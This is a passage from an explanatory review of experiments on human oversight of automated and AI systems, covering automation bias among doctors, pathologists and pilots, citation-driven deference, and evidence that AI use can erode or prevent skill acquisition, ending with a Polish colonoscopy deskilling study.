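A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or if it left people less control within a stage. The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that performance always rose with the degree of automation.

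Routine performance rose with more automation, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 studies. When the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse, with a correlation of −0.34 across nine studies. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. People's awareness of what was going on also declined with more automation, but the relationship was weaker, and two of the 11 studies that measured awareness found the opposite.

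The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing automation that only informs people with automation that chooses an action for them. The correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than its size suggests. The steeper trade-off is the main basis for advising designers to leave people some part in choosing actions.

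The correlations also show only the direction of the effects. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis had to rank the conditions in each study, and it can't be used to estimate how many extra errors a given increase in automation will cause. All but four of the experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning think that running a power station or similar plant differs in kind from a simple laboratory task, and that researchers should derive principles from observing complex work instead.

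A complete breakdown is also fairly easy to notice. These results therefore concern handover more than error detection.

### Doctors and AI advice

A doctor who receives advice from AI software has to decide whether that advice is right, usually with the evidence in front of her. She doesn't have to watch a gauge for half an hour, so one might expect her to judge the advice better than Skitka's students, who were operating a joystick at the same time.

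Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms at every level of experience, and that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. Seniority may not solve the problem, however, because Mosier and colleagues had found that experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that their automation failed to announce. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe another 2023 experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

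The doctors in these studies may not have known enough about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, tested physicians who had studied it. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's suggestions. The trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify*, called for errors in three of the six cases, in random order, and allowed participants to use conventional resources as well.

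About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Those exposed to flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so twenty hours of training evidently didn't fully protect the physicians. Since half of the cases came with sound advice and nobody had to consult the chatbot, the difference in average scores probably understates how much a wrong suggestion harms the reasoning of a doctor who reads it.

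The trial can't show whether 20 hours of training helped, because every participant had received it. It also can't show that bad advice is worse than none. Both groups had ChatGPT, so part of the gap between them may come from the good advice that one group received in all six cases. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, reports a trial of one remedy.

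Other trials have used the AI's own output, without planted errors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not produce a statistically significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well when the researchers tested it alone. In a later trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and again they weren't clearly better than GPT-4 alone.

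If doctors anchor on what the AI tells them, they might do better by forming their own view first. In a 2026 randomised trial, Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Bokov and colleagues report that both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that doctors and AI together still weren't clearly superior to the AI alone. So the order of opinions doesn't seem to be the main reason the combination falls short.

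Some of the shortfall comes from doctors who ignore good advice. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested an AI agent on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Its first diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 66% for the one senior specialist. Five of the junior specialists then diagnosed the cases again after seeing the agent's output. All five improved, but each corrected only between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, and they occasionally adopted a wrong suggestion. Even a perfect overseer wouldn't have corrected every error, because the agent was also wrong on many of these cases.

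Meta-analyses show the same general pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is uncomfortable for oversight because organisations have most reason to install a system when it is better than their staff. Reviews from 2026 of clinicians using language models also find an average gain over clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but results differ widely between studies and there is a substantial risk that unfavourable ones went unpublished.

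### Two measures of reliance

Average accuracy hides two separate abilities, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A framework by Schemmer and colleagues measures each of them on the cases where it matters:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who was wrong switches to right advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who was right resists wrong advice.

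A perfect overseer would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would have the opposite scores. Cases where the person and the AI are both right, or both wrong, don't count towards either.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues applied these measures to 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After choosing an answer, they saw the answer given by CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and displays the passages it relied on. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Across the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

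The physicians were initially wrong while CORA was right in 171 decisions, and they switched in 110 of these, so their relative AI reliance was 64%. They were initially right while CORA was wrong in 48 decisions, and they kept their answer in 31, so their relative self-reliance was 65%. They didn't follow CORA blindly, but they gave up a right answer about one time in three when CORA contradicted it.

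Whether the advice helps at these rates depends on who is usually right when the physician and the AI disagree. Suppose that one side is right in each of 100 disagreements, and that the physician accepts right advice 64% of the time and resists wrong advice 65% of the time. If the AI is right in 80 of them, she corrects about 51 of her errors and abandons 7 right answers. If the AI is right in only 20, she corrects about 13 errors and abandons 28 right answers. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but in the second she would be more accurate without the software. She breaks even when the AI is right in about 36 of the 100. CORA was right in 171 of 219, which is why accuracy rose so much.

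### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Developers add citations partly so that users can check an answer. Chanda and colleagues split the physicians' decisions by whether they judged at least one passage to support CORA's answer.

| | Wrong physician switched to right advice | Right physician resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed to support the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
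| No passage seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians accepted more of the system's right answers, and far more of its wrong ones, when the answers appeared to have support. They abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions in which a wrong one seemed to have support. They didn't reliably distinguish passages that established the system's claim from passages that were merely about the right disease and drug.

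The physicians had reason to be swayed by citations, though. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting passage, and 66% of the time when they didn't. In the disagreements where a passage seemed to support CORA, the physicians corrected 93 errors and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 78. If they had accepted CORA's answer every time, they would have corrected 121 errors and lost 23 right answers, a net gain of 98. By that standard they deferred too little. But an overseer needs some way to recognise when the system is wrong, and the passages that were supposed to help made CORA's errors harder to see.

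The citation result is also less certain than the gain in accuracy, because it depends on 48 decisions and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician whom the answer had already persuaded may have rated the passages more generously, which would make the rating partly a result of deference as well as a cause of it. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations, which could settle this.

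### Twelve harmful switches in 5,264 readings

In a larger trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, once with the paper's AI model and once without, four weeks apart, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76 with the AI, and the pathologists' confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 on a ten-point scale.

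The AI improved 477 diagnoses, while 32 got worse. The pathologist had been right alone and then agreed with a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of those 32 cases. That is 0.2% of the 5,264 readings, which makes automation bias look negligible.

However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of the readings, and automation bias towards a wrong answer can't occur in the others. In those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one 93 times and was correct 26 times, so the pathologists caught 22% of the AI's errors. If all 26 correct diagnoses came from pathologists who had also been right without the AI, they resisted wrong advice in 26 of about 38 cases, or 68%, which is about the same as the dermatologists' 65%. If some of the 26 had been wrong at first, the rate was lower. The difference between 12 in 5,264 and 17 in 48 is mostly due to the researchers using different denominators.

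In 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. These cases shouldn't be counted as automation bias, since no pathologist gave up a right answer because of the AI. But they are still a problem for oversight, because slides that are hard for the software are often hard for people too. Pathologists working alone were wrong about one time in six over all the cases, but at least two times in three on the cases the AI got wrong. A hospital that multiplied the overall error rates of the pathologists and the AI would therefore greatly underestimate how often both would fail.

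A "switch" here means that a pathologist gave different answers in two readings a month apart, and people sometimes change their minds without any advice. At least 19 of the 32 worsened diagnoses occurred when the AI was right, so some of the 12 harmful switches might have happened anyway. Also, since eight pathologists read every case, the 120 wrong predictions probably come from only 15 cases, and a different 15 could give quite a different result.

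### What the overseers added

Three of these experiments report enough detail to compare people's performance with that of the system they were using. The third row of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows the score someone would get by always accepting the system's output.

| | Students, simulated flight | Physicians, skin questions | Pathologists, lung slides |
|---|---|---|---|
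| Correct without the system | 84% | 71% | 83% |
| Correct with the system | 89% | 83% | 92% |
| Correct if they had always followed it | 88% | 87.5% | 98% |
| Wrong advice on which they were still correct | 35% | 34% | 22% |

In the checking rule above, d, the chance that a check finds an error, was 0.6. When the system gave wrong advice, the people in these experiments detected the error at a rate of between 0.2 and 0.35. They had to do the task as well as check the advice, but so do most overseers at work.

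All three groups did better with the system than without it, and this matters more to a patient than whether her doctor showed automation bias. The physicians and pathologists would have done better still by accepting all of its advice, because they rejected so much good advice. The pathologists gave a wrong final diagnosis well over 300 times when the AI's prediction was right, compared with 94 times when it was wrong. An instruction to be more sceptical of the AI would have prevented some of the 94 errors, but it could easily have added more to the 300.

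These results don't show that the hospital should remove the pathologist. The software may have performed unusually well in the experiments. In the dermatology experiment, for example, the researchers chose the best open model on the same benchmark that supplied the questions, and left out questions for which the system hadn't found enough evidence. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second test. An overseer who catches only one error in four could be well worth her salary if she catches the dangerous ones. None of the three experiments weighted errors by the harm they would do.

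### Overseeing a discriminatory system

A system's accuracy may also not show who its errors harm. In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some worked with a system that discriminated, others with one designed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had some influence.

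This is a harder test than spotting a false fire warning. A recommendation to hire one of two reasonable candidates can look sensible, and the discrimination appears only when someone counts hundreds of recommendations. Even an attentive overseer who sees one pair of applicants at a time may see no sign of it. The problem is easier to find at the systemic layer of oversight.

Participants' priorities were a problem as well as their attention. In interviews after the experiment, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, they lacked fitting intentions as well as knowledge. Better training in how the system works would help only with the lack of knowledge.

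### How far the results carry over to work

Experimenters planted the errors in some of these studies, which is the usual criticism of this research. Skitka's students used an aid that failed on 12 events in 100, and half of the AI-trained physicians' cases could come with bad advice. Few employers would buy a system that was wrong so often. People generally watch less carefully for rare errors than for common ones, so the participants probably did better than overseers at work would. In the dermatology and pathology studies, the errors were the AI's own, and people still missed most of them.

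The experiments were also short. The students flew for a little over an hour, and the dermatologists needed 20 to 30 minutes. Over months, an overseer might become more careless as nothing goes wrong. She might also learn where the system is weak, which the dermatologists couldn't do because nobody told them whether the advice was right. A radiologist who finds out a week later that the software missed a bleed will look harder at similar scans. Experiments this short can't show which tendency is stronger.

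The participants' decisions also put no jobs or patients at risk. The students took part for course credit, and the dermatologists answered written questions at home. Real consequences might make people more careful, in which case the experiments exaggerate automation bias. But a hospital doctor has a queue of patients and may have to explain every override to a manager, and these pressures could increase the bias. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals in a realistic simulator, which suggests that professionalism may not be enough to prevent such errors. However, they too knew that they couldn't crash.

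Several studies used procedures that favoured independent judgment more than ordinary work does. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, then rate every passage it cited. A busy doctor may read the AI's answer first and open none of the sources. She would then have no answer of her own to defend, and researchers could not calculate her relative self-reliance because they would not know what she would have decided alone.

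Finally, most of the doctors had trained and worked for years without these systems. Nearly half of the dermatologists had practised for at least ten years after their residency. Their 65% resistance to wrong advice shows how experienced doctors perform when they use a new tool for half an hour. It may not predict how the same doctors would perform after five years of daily use, or how younger doctors who have never worked without the tool would perform.

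## Experiments on losing skills and on never acquiring them

Deskilling and failure to acquire skill require different experiments, though people often treat them as one problem because both can leave an overseer unable to do the work herself. To study loss, researchers test trained people after a period without practice and compare the results with earlier scores. To study failure to acquire skill, they let some learners use a tool and others not, then test everyone without it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls failure to acquire skill the more awkward problem because it affects junior staff, whom companies are already hiring less. An expert who has lost a skill can take a refresher course, but that isn't an option for a junior who never learned it.

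### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles about skills that people had learned and then left unused. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary between people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee fell to a level that about five in six trainees had exceeded when training ended.

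| Kind of task or test | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 0.75 |
| Cognitive tasks | 1.15 |
| Tasks scored on speed | 0.32 |
| Tasks scored on accuracy | 1.00 |
| Fixed sequences, such as a preflight check | 0.71 |
| Continuous tasks, such as tracking or problem-solving | 1.04 |
| Retest in conditions like those of training | 0.94 |
| Retest in different conditions | 2.07 |

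This is bad news for overseers, whose work is mostly cognitive and depends on accuracy. They may also have to take over in an emergency very different from their training. But the figure for different conditions comes from only four results, and the figure for speed comes from 637 of the 8,719 participants. The finding that people retain fixed sequences better than continuous tasks also needs some caution, because it contradicts what Arthur and colleagues expected from earlier research.

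These data are too inconsistent to give a rate of forgetting. The average loss was 1.01 after one to seven days, 1.52 in the second week, 0.65 between one and three months, and 1.27 after more than a year. People don't regain a skill by waiting, so the differences must come largely from what each study tested and how. About half of the results concerned gaps of a week or less, only three concerned gaps of more than a year, and 88% came from laboratories.

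Later researchers have made similar complaints. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 effects, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which covered short periods without practice. According to *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), researchers still can't say definitively how much skill people keep after a period of disuse. The monthly rate in the skill model above is therefore still a guess.

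Overseers also differ from the people in these studies, who didn't use their skill during the study interval. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed a task in their heads, because they counted that as practice. An overseer watches a system do the work she used to do, and may think it through as she watches. A 1994 meta-analysis by Driskell, Copper and Moran found that mental practice helps people retain cognitive tasks more than physical ones. So an overseer who works out each decision for herself might keep her cognitive skills, which would otherwise fade fastest.

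### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether pilots who supervise automation keep their skills. They built on a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

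The 16 pilots in the 2014 experiment flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. They spent about five hours in a simulator while the researchers removed different parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director shows a pilot which control movements to make). Flying this way on arrival, the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with 16 pilots a real decline could easily go undetected. They had more trouble when they were busier. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets after breaking off a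 landing.

Navigation was much worse. The pilots normally relied on a computer that follows the planned route and shows it on a map. Without it they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. All but one could tune the radio correctly. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without an error of this kind. Most of them still knew how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

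The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that normally announce an instrument failure, then introduced three faults:

- *Faulty altimeter*: all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off.
- *Faulty heading indicator*: 15 remarked on the problem, 10 checked the other instruments, and 9 worked out what had failed.
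- *False airspeed on every display*: all 16 remarked on the problem, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

The pilots were good at noticing that something was odd but less good at working out what it was before it affected the flight. Pilots who said their regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar faults, which would fit Bainbridge's warning that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of.

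Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the navigation computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots lose their skills when they "set it and forget it" instead of following along with the automation.

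If they are right, good monitoring would help maintain the skill that monitoring requires. But the evidence is thin. The researchers measured wandering thoughts on the same day as the errors, so some pilots may have been paying less attention that day. Weaker pilots may also find it harder to stay engaged. To separate these explanations, someone would have to assign pilots to follow the automation closely for months and then test them.

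The experiment also can't establish how much skill anyone had lost, because the researchers tested each pilot only once. They had no earlier scores and no comparison group of 747 pilots who still practised with radio beacons. Some of these pilots may have made the same mistakes when they were new. Loss is the most likely explanation because the pattern matches the 1971 study, which tested people before and after.

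The good result for hand-flying may not last either. All 16 pilots had considerable hand-flying training early in their careers, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots whose training emphasizes it less. Those pilots may never master the skill in the first place.

### High practice scores, lower exam scores

Schools are a fairly good place to test whether AI interferes with learning, because teachers already examine students without help. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, which Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025. One group practised maths in the ordinary way, another had a chatbot that would supply answers, and a third had an AI tutor designed to make students engage with the problem.

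During practice, students using the chatbot scored 48% higher than those working without AI, and students using the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

A practice score with AI measures what the student and the tool can do together. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who describes people in this position as "basically borrowing skills from the AI". A school that chose tools by practice scores would have preferred the chatbot to ordinary lessons, although students learned less with it. The tutor avoided this harm and more than doubled practice scores, but it produced no detectable gain in exam results.

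In a study with more encouraging results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI system that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, and those who had used the system kept some of the gain when it went down. Less experienced agents had apparently picked up habits of the best ones. Tsipursky suggests that the effect on skills depends on what people do with the advice. An agent can revise a suggested reply and see how the customer reacts, whereas a student who copies an answer gets no practice.

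This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. Their evidence also differs in kind, because nobody assigned the outages at random to measure learning. A support agent can become much better by imitating good replies, but imitation may help an overseer less, because she has to recognise when the system's example is bad.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. All of them could read instructions and examples, and half could also ask a chat assistant for help, which could write the complete solution on request. After at most 35 minutes, they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

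The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen did the research as a fellow. The difference reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could have been chance. AI did help people complete the work, since everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

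Anthropic describes the participants, who were new to Trio, as "mostly junior", but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The AI group had lower average scores at every level of experience, so the result may apply to experienced engineers learning something new as well as to trainees. It doesn't show that experienced engineers would lose skills they already had.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

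| Way of using the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
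| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about the same as those who had no AI. People who had the AI write everything finished two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked only about concepts, but scored 26 points lower.

These groups are very small, and the 86% is the average of two people. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious programmers who would have done well anyway.

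### Why finding errors matters most

The largest gap in the quiz was on debugging, which means recognising that code is wrong and working out why, and the smallest was on reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is more tentative than the overall result. If it holds up, AI users fell furthest behind in the skill an overseer needs most.

A programmer who oversees a coding agent doesn't need to remember how to write every command, since she can look it up or ask the agent. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of the quiz for a similar reason. But if the agent writes faulty code and its checks miss the fault, someone has to recognise it. Much of her value as an overseer comes from this ability, because accepting correct code requires no skill.

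A modest loss of skill can noticeably increase the harm even when the system gets no worse. In the earlier example, a system made 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the overseer had a 60% chance of catching each one, so eight got through. If her chance of catching an error fell in the same proportion as the quiz score, which dropped from 67 to 50, it would be about 45%, and 11 errors would get through, over a third more. This is a rough calculation, since a quiz score isn't a detection rate, and the real effect could be larger or smaller.

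Debugging is also hard to learn with an assistant that writes correct code on the first attempt, because there are no errors to fix. The programmers without AI made more errors and had to resolve them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned to debug. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators. Passing each error back to the assistant may be no better, since the people who did this had the lowest scores and took the longest.

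Evidence from longer periods is limited. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building web pages. Those who relied more on AI gained less skill, but this was a correlation, and it may have arisen because students who struggle have more reason to ask for help.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* also cites a 2024 finding by Joyner and colleagues that people may not notice the skill they lose from using AI. Shen and Tamkin's participants seem to have been partly aware of what they were missing, because those with AI said they had learned less. That awareness might prompt a learner to study more, but she still wouldn't know which errors she can't recognise.

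### Giving up once the AI has gone

An overseer who takes over from a failed system also has to persist with a problem that the system would normally handle. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments on persistence. They recruited American adults online and gave some of them GPT-5, which already had the correct answers to most of the problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers counted a skip as giving up.

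| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after no AI | Solved alone, after AI | Skipped, after no AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment's exclusion rule was flawed. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. It therefore probably removed most of the weakest members of the group without AI but left those in the AI group.

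In the second experiment, which repeated the one on fractions, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The difference in accuracy shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The reading experiment found a difference in both. The drop in accuracy therefore appeared in every experiment, but the evidence that people give up more is weaker.

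"Deskilling" is the wrong name for this result, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just practiced on increasingly difficult problems and seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong, so they were warmed up in a way that the people who copied answers were not. Liu and colleagues also suggest that fast help makes unaided work seem more tedious by comparison.

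The participants had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. A pilot or a doctor has much stronger reasons. The researchers also tested people immediately, so the effect might wear off after a few minutes. But an overseer can lose her system just as suddenly, and the first few minutes after she takes over may matter most.

Liu and colleagues asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used it. Those who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who wanted hints. This difference may not be a good reason to tell people to ask for hints, because the participants chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, although they had received no more help than the control group, which solved 77%. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though a test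 of three easy problems hadn't shown a significant difference.

The same kind of self-selection could explain part of the gap between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers, and part of the gaps between Shen and Tamkin's types of AI user. Changing how a person uses AI might therefore help less than these comparisons suggest. The school experiment is better evidence on this point because the researchers, rather than the students, chose who got the guided tutor.

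### From an hour of learning to years of work

Both research teams found smaller effects when they improved their experiments. In a pilot with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found a gap in quiz scores of 1.7 standard deviations. The gap was 0.74 in the main experiment, where they gave participants some help with basic Python. For Liu and colleagues, the gap in accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.20 between the two fractions experiments. Small experiments that detect an effect often overestimate it. With 26 people in each group, a gap of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 1.3. Shen and Tamkin's paper had not been peer reviewed when Lenharo reported on it in June 2026.

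The programmers took their quiz minutes after the task, so it isn't clear whether the difference would persist. Someone who learned little about Trio on the first day might catch up after a week of using it, or she might give every later task to the AI and never catch up. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui that found lasting deficits among undergraduates after coursework with AI. This suggests that the gap doesn't always close by itself, though coursework is much shorter than an apprenticeship.

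The best-studied groups are mostly not overseers. School students and online volunteers had little or no professional skill to lose, and the programmers were learning something new. The pilots were experts, but researchers observed them only once. Evidence that AI has made experienced professionals worse at their own work comes mainly from observational studies, such as one of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies.

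None of these experiments followed professionals for years. To settle the matter, researchers would have to assign some professionals to work with a system and others to work without it, and regularly test both groups with the system off, including errors for them to find. Testing before the start would reveal who had lost a skill, and including trainees would reveal who had failed to gain one. But it would be hard to stop people in the group without the system from using it. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, where the tasks took only about an hour, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record people's screens. Few professionals would accept being recorded for several years, and an employer who believed that the system improved the work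 might not want to withhold it from half the staff.

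## Observations of workplaces that rely on automation

Professionals sometimes have to work without a system they normally use, because a server fails, their employer gives up the software or a trial protocol requires it to be off that day. Researchers can then compare their unaided work with their earlier work. These comparisons involve real patients and clients, and sometimes professionals who have used the system for years. But researchers can't control what else changes between the two periods, and many other things changed in the best-known case.

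### Four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who examine the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

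In November and December 2021, four Polish clinics installed AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, and the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years.

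Before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

Detection of the most dangerous growths showed no sign of falling. The doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. Both are rare, though, so the study could have missed a modest decline.

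A comment reprinted in Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study by Budzyń and colleagues "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The researchers themselves wrote more cautiously that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload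 could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time.

A doctor in a hurry may pull the camera out faster and see less. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which could have tested this explanation.

The patients in the two periods also differed. Those in the second were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age group and sex made little difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the clinics installed the software. But the researchers could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks the adjustment probably didn't remove all the differences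 between the two groups. The first period also fell mostly in autumn and the second in winter. Figures from the same months a year earlier, or from clinics that hadn't installed the software, would have helped to rule out a seasonal effect.

In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations done with AI, down from 28.4% before they had any software. In an earlier randomised trial, the same product raised detection by about a fifth, and a similar gain would have taken the Polish doctors from 28% to about 34%. Detection fell whether the software was on or off, as would be expected if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed. A loss of skill could also lower both rates, because a doctor has to bring a growth into view before the software can mark it.

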